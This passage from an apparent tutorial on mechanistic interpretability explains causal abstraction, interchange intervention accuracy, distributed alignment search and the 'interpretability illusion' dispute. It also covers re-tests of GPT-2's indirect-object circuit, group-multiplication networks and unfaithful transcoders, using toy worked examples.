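Causal scrubbing compares the network only with itself. It uses the explanation to identify swaps that shouldn't harm performance, but it doesn't test what the explanation predicts for swaps that should change the answer. A related approach, causal abstraction, tests those predictions too. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

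The researcher writes the algorithm as a simple causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others, and maps each variable to some of the network's activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on its variables and intervening on the corresponding activations have matching effects.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, which are activation patches that they make in the network and the causal model at the same time. They choose a base input and a source input. In the causal model, they run the base input but give one variable the value it has on the source input. In the network, they do the same with the activations that the map assigns to that variable. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of these trials in which both give the same answer:

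IIA = (trials in which the answers match) / (all trials).

For the toy network, let the causal model have one intermediate variable, V, which copies x. The model's answer is "high" if V is 1 and "low" if V is 0. The network's answer is "high" if y is greater than 1 and "low" otherwise. The table compares a map that matches V with unit A to one that matches V with unit C.

| Base x | Source x | Causal model after the swap | Network after swapping A | Network after swapping C |
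|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | low | low | low |
| 0 | 1 | high | high | low |
| 1 | 0 | low | low | high |
| 1 | 1 | high | high | high |

The map to A has an IIA of 100 per cent. The map to C scores 50 per cent, although C does nothing, because the explanation predicts no change in half of the trials and an idle unit always gets those right. So an IIA of 50 per cent isn't evidence that an explanation is half right. Interpreting the score requires knowing what an idle unit would have scored on the same trials.

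### Stating how far an idealised account holds

Explanation 1 ignores B, but the causal model still has a perfect score in the table because B is too small to turn a low answer into a high one. Suppose instead that B is 20 on one run in ten and +1 or −1 on the rest. When B is 20, it adds 2 to y, so the network's answer is "high" whatever A is. The causal model is wrong whenever B is 20 in the base run and x is 0 in the source run. If x is 0 in half of the runs, this happens in one trial in twenty, so the IIA is 95 per cent.

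The claim that B has no effect is false in either case, but we can now say how much it matters. As an account of high and low answers, the causal model holds in 95 per cent of trials over all runs and in 100 per cent over runs in which B is +1 or −1. On the second set of runs, the prediction 2V is also always within 0.1 of y itself. An approximate abstraction is a claim of this sort. It specifies the inputs, the interventions, the tolerance and how often the account has to be right, which makes an idealisation falsifiable.

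The percentage doesn't show where the errors fall. All the failures in this example occur when B is 20, and among those runs the causal model is wrong every time it predicts "low", so the 95 per cent shouldn't reassure anyone who cares about those runs. The score also doesn't explain why an account fails. An account that was perfect except for one serious mistake about a rarely used part could also get 95 per cent.

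### Learning the map

With three units, we can try every map that matches V with a single unit. In a language model, there are far more possible maps, and the information researchers want may be spread over many units. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes a clear limitation of the early methods, which required researchers to work out which alignments to test themselves. A wrong guess could make them miss a real causal structure.

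A later method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns the map automatically by searching for directions in a layer's activations. We can picture the activations of a three-unit layer on any run as a point in three-dimensional space, where a direction is a fixed mixture of the units. DAS adjusts its directions until swapping activations along them makes the network give the answers that the causal model predicts. This is much more powerful than guessing the map, but it also means that DAS selects whatever directions pass the test.

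### A dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a direction can pass by activating a route the network doesn't normally use. Let h(base) and h(source) be a layer's activations on the two inputs, and let v be a direction of length 1. Patching along v gives

h(patched) = h(base) + (v·h(source) − v·h(base)) v,

where v·h is how far the activations extend in the direction v. The patch changes the activations along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone.

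They illustrated the problem with a small network that copies its input, x. It has three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is

y = 0h₁ + 2h₂ + 1h₃.

The unit h₃ carries x to the output. The unit h₁ contains x but is disconnected from the output, as C is in the other toy network. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never changes on ordinary inputs.

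Suppose x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Patching h₂ alone changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs.

The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 in this direction, so patching it adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as patching h₃ gives. The patch works because h₁ differs between the inputs and h₂ affects the output, although on ordinary runs neither unit carries x to the output.

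An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of a direction that has no effect and patching along what remains. If the patch stops working, the original direction probably relied on a dormant pathway.

They applied this check to GPT-2 small on a sentence-completion task in which one of two names appears twice and the right answer is the other name. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second. They searched an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task and, separately, the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by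 the logit difference, and how often it made the model choose the wrong one.

| What they patched | Average reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction DAS found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
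| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction within the layer removed nearly half of that preference. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect under the same test, so patching a single direction doesn't always mislead.

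### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They say a direction will often include a part with no effect on later layers, because inputs make activations vary in many directions and nothing in training has to prevent this. They see this as just a fact about how networks represent information.

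They support this with the small network, where the unit h₃ is plainly a correct answer. Removing the part of its direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By that check, h₃ would therefore count as an illusion too.

The figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the direction at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes the check. But the misleading direction then passes too. Because the output is a single number, removing the ineffective part of any direction that affects it leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1). The check therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in a network this simple.

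Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the coordinates gives an equivalent description in which the misleading direction takes the place of h₃. They think real models are different because a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP layer with those of the residual stream, which are separate components. This seems a good reason to judge the dispute by the results from GPT-2.

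Wu and colleagues argue that those results should count as a failure by DAS to find anything, because the direction in the MLP layer changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers in a model that does the task correctly 91.6 per cent of the time. They also criticise the logit difference as a measure, because it can fall by about half without the model's answer changing, as happens when a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025.

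Circuits often have several components that contribute to the same signal. Three components that each removed half of the model's preference would together reverse it, even if none of them changed many answers alone. A researcher who looked only at IIA could miss all three. There is therefore a case for measuring both IIA and the change in preference, and for investigating further when one shows a large effect and the other shows almost none.

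The two groups agree about much of what GPT-2 does. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP layer. The groups disagree about whether the MLP result would have misled anyone. It could have misled a researcher who relied on the logit difference and never patched the whole layer.

Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect in a test of factual recall, where they trained a direction on a single pair of facts. The objection from Wu and colleagues is stronger here, because with only one pair the causal model need only be "return the source's answer", which is true of any network that returns answers. The direction also may not work for any other facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

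### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

DAS normally uses only rotations and reflections of a layer's activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a less restricted map can completely hide a mistake. In the original toy network, suppose we describe the units by the three numbers C, A − C and B. This loses no information, because we can recover A, B and C from them. We then match the variable V with the first number, C.

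When x is 0, the three numbers are 0, 0 and B. Swapping in the first number from a run with x = 1 gives 1, 0 and B. Converting these back into activations sets C to 1, and because A − C is 0, A must be 1 too. The output rises to near 2, as the causal model predicts. The IIA is 100 per cent, although V matches the value of the idle unit C. The swap worked because the map changed A as well. This map is not a rotation or a reflection.

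Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a far more general result about maps that can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They show that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, as far as interchange interventions can reveal, if five assumptions hold:

- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends, as with strings of text.
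- No two inputs give the same activations in any layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

The proof builds a map for each layer. Because every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them, along with the value the algorithm would give each variable. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The map can therefore contain the whole algorithm, whether or not the network uses it.

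These assumptions aren't very restrictive. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly satisfy the second one, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice. The theorem does assume that the network and the algorithm give the same answers on ordinary inputs, so it is about explanations that already fit the network's behaviour, which are the ones that interventions are supposed to tell apart.

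Their experiments went beyond the theorem by using networks that couldn't do the task. They used the same kind of sentence as Makelov and colleagues, and trained maps of varying complexity to align Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters with an algorithm whose one intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a complex enough map, they reached an IIA of 100 per cent on models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the map must have supplied whatever the algorithm needed.

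The researchers also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task only around step 3,000, but their most complex map aligned almost perfectly with the algorithm from the start. The scores of the linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the activations, rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

Complex maps can also remove evidence of where a network does something. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to report whether two pairs of inputs were alike, meaning that the inputs matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, an algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the third, but with a complex map it fitted all the layers nearly perfectly.

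### Limits on the map and new inputs

One answer is to allow only linear maps. They excluded the trick with C and A − C, and they distinguished trained from untrained Pythia models much better. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, so a good score can't prove that they do. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix, so a linear map might miss a real variable. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too may have partly learned it.

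Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is reason to think the features are linear. That is sensible, though it leaves a lot to the researcher's judgement.

A more direct safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and its IIA was low on sentences with entirely different names.

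The new inputs have to differ from the training sentences in the right way. Holding back some sentences isn't enough, because the maps in the main experiments also did well on sentences that weren't in the training data, including with the random models. An account of how a model keeps track of names should still work when the names change. If the map fails on new names, the account has support only for the names used to train the map.

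## Three accounts of networks that were tested and revised

The most closely studied account of how a language model keeps track of names concerns GPT-2 small and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit for this task, and other researchers have re-tested the circuit repeatedly. Researchers have also re-tested explanations of small networks that multiply in a mathematical group, and explanations read off a substitute network. In all three cases the first evidence was good, but later tests found faults that it had missed.

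### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

They worked backwards from the output. Path patching showed them which attention heads affected the output directly, then which heads affected those heads, and so on towards the input. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. (The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.)

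| Class of head | Where it attends | What it is said to do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | From "went" back to the first "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | From the second "John" to the first | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | From the second "John" to "went" | Sends the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (4 heads) | From the end to the second "John" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
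| Name mover (3 heads) | From the end to "Mary" | Copies the name it attends to into the output |
| Negative name mover (2 heads) | From the end to "Mary" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover (8 heads) | Varies | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested several of these roles directly. They checked whether the name movers copy names by calculating what each head would output if it attended to a single name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five candidates more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

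They also checked what the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on, not just whether these heads matter. When they patched in the heads' outputs from sentences where the repeated name first occurred in a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. So the heads seem to pass on where the repeated name first occurred, and very little about which name it was.

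To score the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the activations of heads outside the circuit with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because eight other heads took over. Only four of the eight closely resembled name movers. They guessed that dropout had led the model to develop these backups, but self-repair also occurs in models trained without it.

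*Interpretability in the Wild* reports several limitations of its circuit. The circuit looked complete when researchers removed random groups of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst groups found some whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit's score and the model's, which is most of the model's original score of 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads also came closer to the model's score than the full circuit did, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. The circuit contains only attention heads, although the model also needs its MLP layers for the task. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the task impossible. The 87 per cent score therefore measures the heads with the MLP layers running as usual, and nobody had established what those layers contribute.

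### What the 87 per cent measures

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the scoring with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of connections but had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent. This worried them because this version of the test best matches the original hypothesis. Scores fell when they ablated every position, and tended to fall when they used activations from single sentences instead of averages.

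The score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, a score of 100 per cent. Scoring each sentence first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5. The second method also gave much higher scores on the real sentences. A few sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's logit difference, the divisor, is close to zero. More importantly, the scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned as much as 50 percentage points, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

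Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. Replacing activations with averages from similar sentences preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit only has to choose between names to score well. Setting activations to zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name.

They showed the same thing in tiny transformers that software had compiled from a known program. One connection carried only information about word positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection is part of the circuit under that test. Swapping in the activation from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both inputs, so the connection is not part of the circuit under the swap test. Three automated search methods relied on swaps, but earlier researchers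 had graded them against the zero-ablation circuit and found that they fell short. All three methods scored perfectly when graded against the circuit for swaps.

The 87 per cent figure therefore depends on the scoring method as well as the circuit, and two groups using different methods could have identified different circuits in the same model. This doesn't show that Wang and colleagues gave any head the wrong role.

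### The worst sentences

An average can hide serious failures, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the sentences on which the circuit differed most from the model, as measured by KL divergence. They replaced the activations outside the circuit with activations from a second sentence that had the same place and object but different names.

The average divergence was 0.59, but the worst of a million pairs of sentences reached 8.83. A circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small for completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year never exceeded 0.60. One of the bad cases was an ordinary sentence in which Alicia and Steven have fun at a hospital and Steven gives a kiss to someone. The model answered "Alicia", but the circuit gave the wrong answer, "Steven", with high confidence.

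When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed the second sentence to have a different place and object as well, the average rose to 5.15. They thought this was fair, because nothing in the three-step account depends on the place or the object. But in many of the worst cases, the circuit's top answer was "them". The second sentence mentioned three different people, so "them" would have been a sensible ending. As one would expect from Miller and colleagues' argument, parts outside the circuit therefore seem to help determine whether the answer should be a name at all, which a logit difference between two names can't measure.

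Sentences mentioning kisses or necklaces were common among the failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that some parts of the model are inactive in most sentences but contribute in romantic ones. If so, the circuit omits parts that the model uses, but nobody has identified them. The failures also included sentences mentioning basketballs, which this explanation would not cover.

### A circuit that did better than the model

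According to the three-step account, the model discards every repeated name, so it should have no name left to output when both names occur twice. This happens, for instance, when a remark that Mary was happy comes just before John gives the drink. Wang and colleagues had already tested the model on such passages, and it preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. Repeating "Mary" made errors more common, as the account predicted, but the model still preferred the right name about three times in four.

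Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit on such sentences as well.

| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

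The circuit should have failed on the last two rows, but it did better than the model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the circuit's diagram, only the second "John" sends information through the duplicate-token and induction heads, because only that route mattered in the original sentences. The test replaces the signal on every other route with an average, including the route that would carry information about the repeated "Mary". The S-inhibition heads then suppress only "John", which is always the wrong answer, so the ablation in effect supplies the right one. In the full model, one of these heads divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John".

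They also searched for circuits for the new sentences. These circuits used all the same heads as the original and shared 92 per cent of their connections with it when "Mary" occurred twice, and 85 per cent when it occurred three times. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is true of the list of heads, but the three-step algorithm did worse, because it predicts failure on sentences that the model usually gets right. The algorithm seems to have the right heads but the wrong account of what they do together.

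In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question about the same task. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in which name is repeated, and copied the outputs of a few heads at the last word from one sentence to the other. They counted a success when the model switched to the other sentence's answer. In GPT-2 small, copying a set of three heads succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, but no pair did. In each of five models with the same architecture and training recipe, which differed from one another only in their random starting point, exactly one pair did.

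Three heads are compatible with a circuit of 26, because a head's output at the last word already depends on earlier heads. But all six models get at least 98.9 per cent of these sentences right, so an account of one can't simply be carried over to another. He and colleagues also measured how often a small sample misleads. When the best set of heads was really half a percentage point short of the threshold, a researcher who tried every candidate on the same 100 sentences would wrongly report a success 38 per cent of the time. With 2,000 sentences, the figure was still 16 per cent. They recommend testing until the evidence meets a standard fixed in advance. The number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the number.

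Researchers still rely on the roles the original paper assigned to heads. Ahmad and colleagues used them to determine in advance which heads an intervention on two name movers could affect.

### Two algorithms for combining shuffles

Small networks that learn to multiply in a group are easier to study, because researchers can check every input. A group is a set of operations in which doing one and then another always has the same effect as some single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone. The shuffles of a pack of cards form a group, with six shuffles for three cards and 120 for five. The network receives two shuffles, x and y, and has to output the single shuffle x⋆y that has the same effect as x followed by y.

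Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm based on group representations. In this sense of the word, a representation gives each shuffle x a matrix ρ(x), a square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the shuffles:

ρ(x⋆y) = ρ(x)ρ(y).

The network supposedly turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and then compares the result with every possible answer z. For each z it computes the score

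tr(ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹)),

where z⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes z and tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal.

With three cards, we can use 3 × 3 matrices of zeros and ones to record where each card goes. The score is the trace, which counts the cards that end up where they started. If z is the right answer, undoing it puts every card back and the score is 3. If z is wrong, the score is 1 or 0, so the right answer always has the highest score.

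Chughtai and colleagues reported that networks consistently learn this algorithm, but that the representations a particular network uses and the order in which it learns them are arbitrary. They drew their evidence from the networks' output scores and weights, and confirmed it with ablations.

Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, disputed this. They found that the neurons respond to cosets, which are equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. All the shuffles that send the top card to the middle form one such block. Here is a simplified version of how a network could use them. Let a be 1 if x sends the top card to the middle, and let b be 1 if y sends the middle card to the bottom. Otherwise they are 0. A neuron that computes

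max(0, a + b − 1)

is active only when both are 1, which means that x⋆y sends the top card to the bottom. The neuron then adds 1 to the score of every z that does the same. If the network has one neuron for each such route, the score of z is the number of cards that z sends to the right place.

That number is 3 for the right answer and 1 or 0 for the others. The matrix algorithm gives exactly the same score for every x, y and z, so comparing outputs can't distinguish the two explanations.

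Some ablations can't distinguish the two accounts either. The entry in the first row and second column of ρ(x) is 1 when x sends the top card to the middle, so it is the same as a. If a researcher deletes everything from the weights except combinations of such entries, the network should keep working under either account.

The accounts differ about what the neurons compute. A layer like this adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero. It has no built-in way to multiply matrices, so the first account has to explain how the product arises, whereas the coset account needs only a sum and a cut-off. The accounts also differ about how many values a neuron's input can take. The six shuffles of three cards correspond to the six ways of rotating or reflecting an equilateral triangle onto itself, which gives a representation with 2 × 2 matrices. An arrow pointing in an arbitrary direction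 can end up pointing in six directions, so a neuron whose input depends on the arrow's direction could receive six different values. If the arrow starts out pointing at a corner, it can end up pointing only at one of the three corners, and the neuron receives the same value for every shuffle in a block, as the coset account predicts.

The triangle also suggests how to combine the accounts. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), by Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross, describes the networks using ρ-sets. A ρ-set is a finite collection of arrows that each matrix only rearranges, like the triangle's three corners. On this account, the networks do use representations, and the cosets appear because the arrows come from a ρ-set. If this is right, Chughtai and colleagues identified real structure in the weights but misdescribed the operation that uses it, while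 Stander and colleagues described the neurons better but left out some of the structure.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and their co-authors also wanted a number for how good an explanation is, so they tried to use each explanation to prove something about a trained network. A program called a verifier works in three stages:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the trained network.
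2. For each x and y, it calculates a minimum for how far the right answer is ahead of the best wrong answer in the idealised version.
3. It calculates a maximum for how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones.

If every score is off by at most d, the lead can shrink by at most 2d. If the lead is 5 and d is 2, a lead of at least 1 remains, so the real network must be right about that pair. If d is 3, the proof fails for that pair, although the network may still be right. The network's accuracy is at least the share of pairs for which the proof succeeds.

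A computer can establish such a guarantee without an explanation by running the network on all 14,400 pairs of five-card shuffles. This corresponds to the "straightforward explanation", and we learn nothing from it. A useful explanation has to make the proof shorter. If a neuron responds only to where the top card goes, the verifier can check one shuffle from each of five blocks instead of all 120. An explanation is therefore scored on the accuracy it guarantees and the computation it saves. A vague explanation saves little, and a false one usually gives an idealised network that is too far from the real one to prove anything.

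*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* reports that gaps in the coset account made it hard to turn into a short proof. The ρ-set account gave non-vacuous guarantees, meaning ones that rule something out, for most of the networks that Wu, Jaburi and their co-authors trained. This is strong evidence for the ρ-set account because the guarantees cover every input. The other networks might work differently, or the proof might have been too crude for them.

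The original toy network, y = 2A + 0.1B + 0C, shows that such a proof exposes a false mechanism only to the extent that the proof depends on the mechanism. Suppose we want to prove whether y is above or below 1. Explanation 1 gives the idealised output 2A, which is always 1 away from the cut-off, and the real output is within 0.1 of it, so the proof works. Explanation 2 gives 2C, which differs from y by 2A − 2C + 0.1B. If the proof uses only the fact that A and C lie between 0 and 1, it has to allow for a difference of 2.1, which is too large to prove the result. Adding the fact that A and C are always equal reduces the difference to at most 0.1, so the proof works even though the explanation is wrong.

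### Explanations read from a substitute network

Researchers could examine every weight in these small networks. For large models, many instead train a substitute for part of the model that is easier to understand, and explain the substitute. A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP layer. It receives the same input as the layer and learns to predict the layer's output, using many features of which only a few are active at a time. Its training penalises both prediction errors and active features.

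The advantage is that the effect of one feature on another becomes easy to calculate. If we ignore attention, feature i contributes

fᵢ × (dᵢ · wⱼ)

to feature j in a later layer. Here fᵢ is how active feature i is on this input, dᵢ is the direction in which it writes and wⱼ is the direction that feature j reads. Only fᵢ depends on the input, so a researcher can study the connection itself once and for all. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* reports that transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders, which describe what activations contain rather than how a layer computes them.

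Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) extends the idea to a whole model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can write to all later ones. Researchers then draw a separate attribution graph for each prompt. They first did this for an 18-layer model, and Lindsey and colleagues later did it for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The substitute is never exact, so the graphs also contain error terms. If an MLP layer outputs 5.0 at some point and the transcoder predicts 4.6, the error term is 0.4. Adding it back makes the substitute's output equal to the model's on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the graph is correct. An error term has lines going out of it but none coming in, because nobody has explained where the 0.4 came from. A graph in which error terms supply much of the answer leaves out much of the mechanism, though it shows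 where the gaps are.

Evidence that a graph is right has to come from the original model. Researchers strengthen or suppress a feature by changing that model's activations along the feature's direction, then check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with features for California, and Claude's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This supports the claim that the model uses an intermediate step for the state, but it is much weaker evidence for the parts of the graph that nobody perturbed.

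### When the substitute computes differently

Even a substitute with very small errors can go wrong, as Olah showed in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with the network that computes absolute values. For each number xᵢ in its input, the network computes

yᵢ = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ).

For any input, one of the two terms is zero and the other is the absolute value. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it recovered these terms almost exactly. The transcoder memorised an answer only when he repeated one input, p, which has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. It was more likely to do so the more often p recurred and the more heavily training penalised active features.

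We can see the difference by changing the input slightly. A feature of this kind might output x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 in each of the first three places whenever that value is positive.

| Input | First three outputs of the real network | First three outputs of the memorised feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| p itself | All 1 | All 1 |
| p with 1.1 in the first place | 1.1 in the first place, 1 in the other two | All 1.1 |
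| p with 0 in the first place | 0 in the first place, 1 in the other two | All 0 |

The feature is perfect on p only because it represents each output as depending on all three inputs. In the real network, each output depends on its own input. An explanation based on this feature includes a part that doesn't exist and would give the wrong reason for each output.

Olah thinks that researchers, himself included, underestimated how much changed when they moved from sparse autoencoders, which describe what activations contain, to transcoders, which describe the computation itself. A poor description of activations may be hard to use, but it won't mislead anyone about the computation. He says the errors of ordinary transcoders are limited because they have to match the model after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably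 have to be the same program.

His proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Near p, the real network's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere in the first three rows and columns, whereas the memorised feature gives 1s throughout. Olah added a penalty to the transcoder's training for the difference between the two tables,

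‖J(layer) − J(transcoder)‖²,

which he could estimate cheaply by testing random directions. The memorised feature disappeared, although some of the features that replaced it were still slightly off.

He doesn't claim this solves the problem for language models. A transcoder might reduce the penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active. Real networks also seem to pack many features into shared neurons, which adds clutter to the Jacobian that a good explanation shouldn't copy. The remedy has worked in one toy case, and someone has to decide how close a match is enough.

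Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained, because a feature can write directly to layers far ahead. They can therefore turn several successive steps into a sum of single steps, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found. It is easy to construct an example of how this could happen. Suppose the first layer of a network computes P, which is 1 when inputs a and b are both 1, and the second layer outputs 1 when P or a third input, c, is 1. The formula

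max(0, a + b − 1) + c − max(0, a + b + c − 2)

gives the same output for every combination of 0s and 1s, but goes straight from the inputs to the output. When a and b are 1 and c is 0, only the first term is active. A single cross-layer feature can write this term both where P belongs and in the final output, so the substitute uses one active feature where the two-step version would need two. If c is usually 0, the penalty on active features favours the single-step version.

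The resulting graph would show "a and b" acting directly on the output and leave out the step from P to the output. Suppressing the feature for "a and b" in the original model wouldn't expose the mistake, because this also removes P, and the output falls to 0, as the graph predicts. To expose it, a researcher would have to force P to 0 after the first layer and leave the feature's supposed direct contribution in place. The graph predicts that the output will stay at 1, but in the real network it falls to 0.

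## How to tell a mistaken circuit from an idealised one

A mistaken circuit and an idealised one can fall short of a network's behaviour by the same amount, so researchers can't tell which one they have from a single score. They have to find out which statements in the account cause the shortfall, using the procedure below. Its first two steps come before any testing. The examples use the toy network y = 2A + 0.1B + 0C.

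1. *State the phenomenon, the contrast, the inputs and the tolerance.* For example, the account might be meant to explain why y is near 2 rather than near 0 on ordinary runs, to within 0.1. This rules out rescuing a failed account by changing the question.
2. *List the parts the account claims are operative, what each does, and every simplification.* Explanation 1 claims that A carries x to the output, and it ignores B. With a list, nobody can later present an oversight as an idealisation.
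3. *Change the claimed parts singly and together.* Changing C alone exposes an idle part. Changing parts in groups stops a backup from making an operative part look idle.
4. *Change what the account leaves out, piece by piece and all at once.* This finds missing parts, and small omissions that add up to a large one.
5. *Test the claimed functions with interchange interventions.* Some swaps should change the answer and others should leave it alone. This rules out an account that names the right part but gives it the wrong job.
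6. *Repeat the tests on new inputs from the stated range, including ones chosen to make the account fail.* This rules out an account that fits only the examples that suggested it.
7. *Compare the results with rival accounts and with controls.* The controls are random circuits of the same size, and the same method applied to a network with random weights. If they do as well, the tests were too easy.

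### Parts that cover for one another

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so removing her throw seems to make no difference. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Slaying the Hydra* to explain why step 3 can go wrong. To fix this, they hold some later parts at their normal values while changing the part under test, which is like assuming that Billy's rock will miss.

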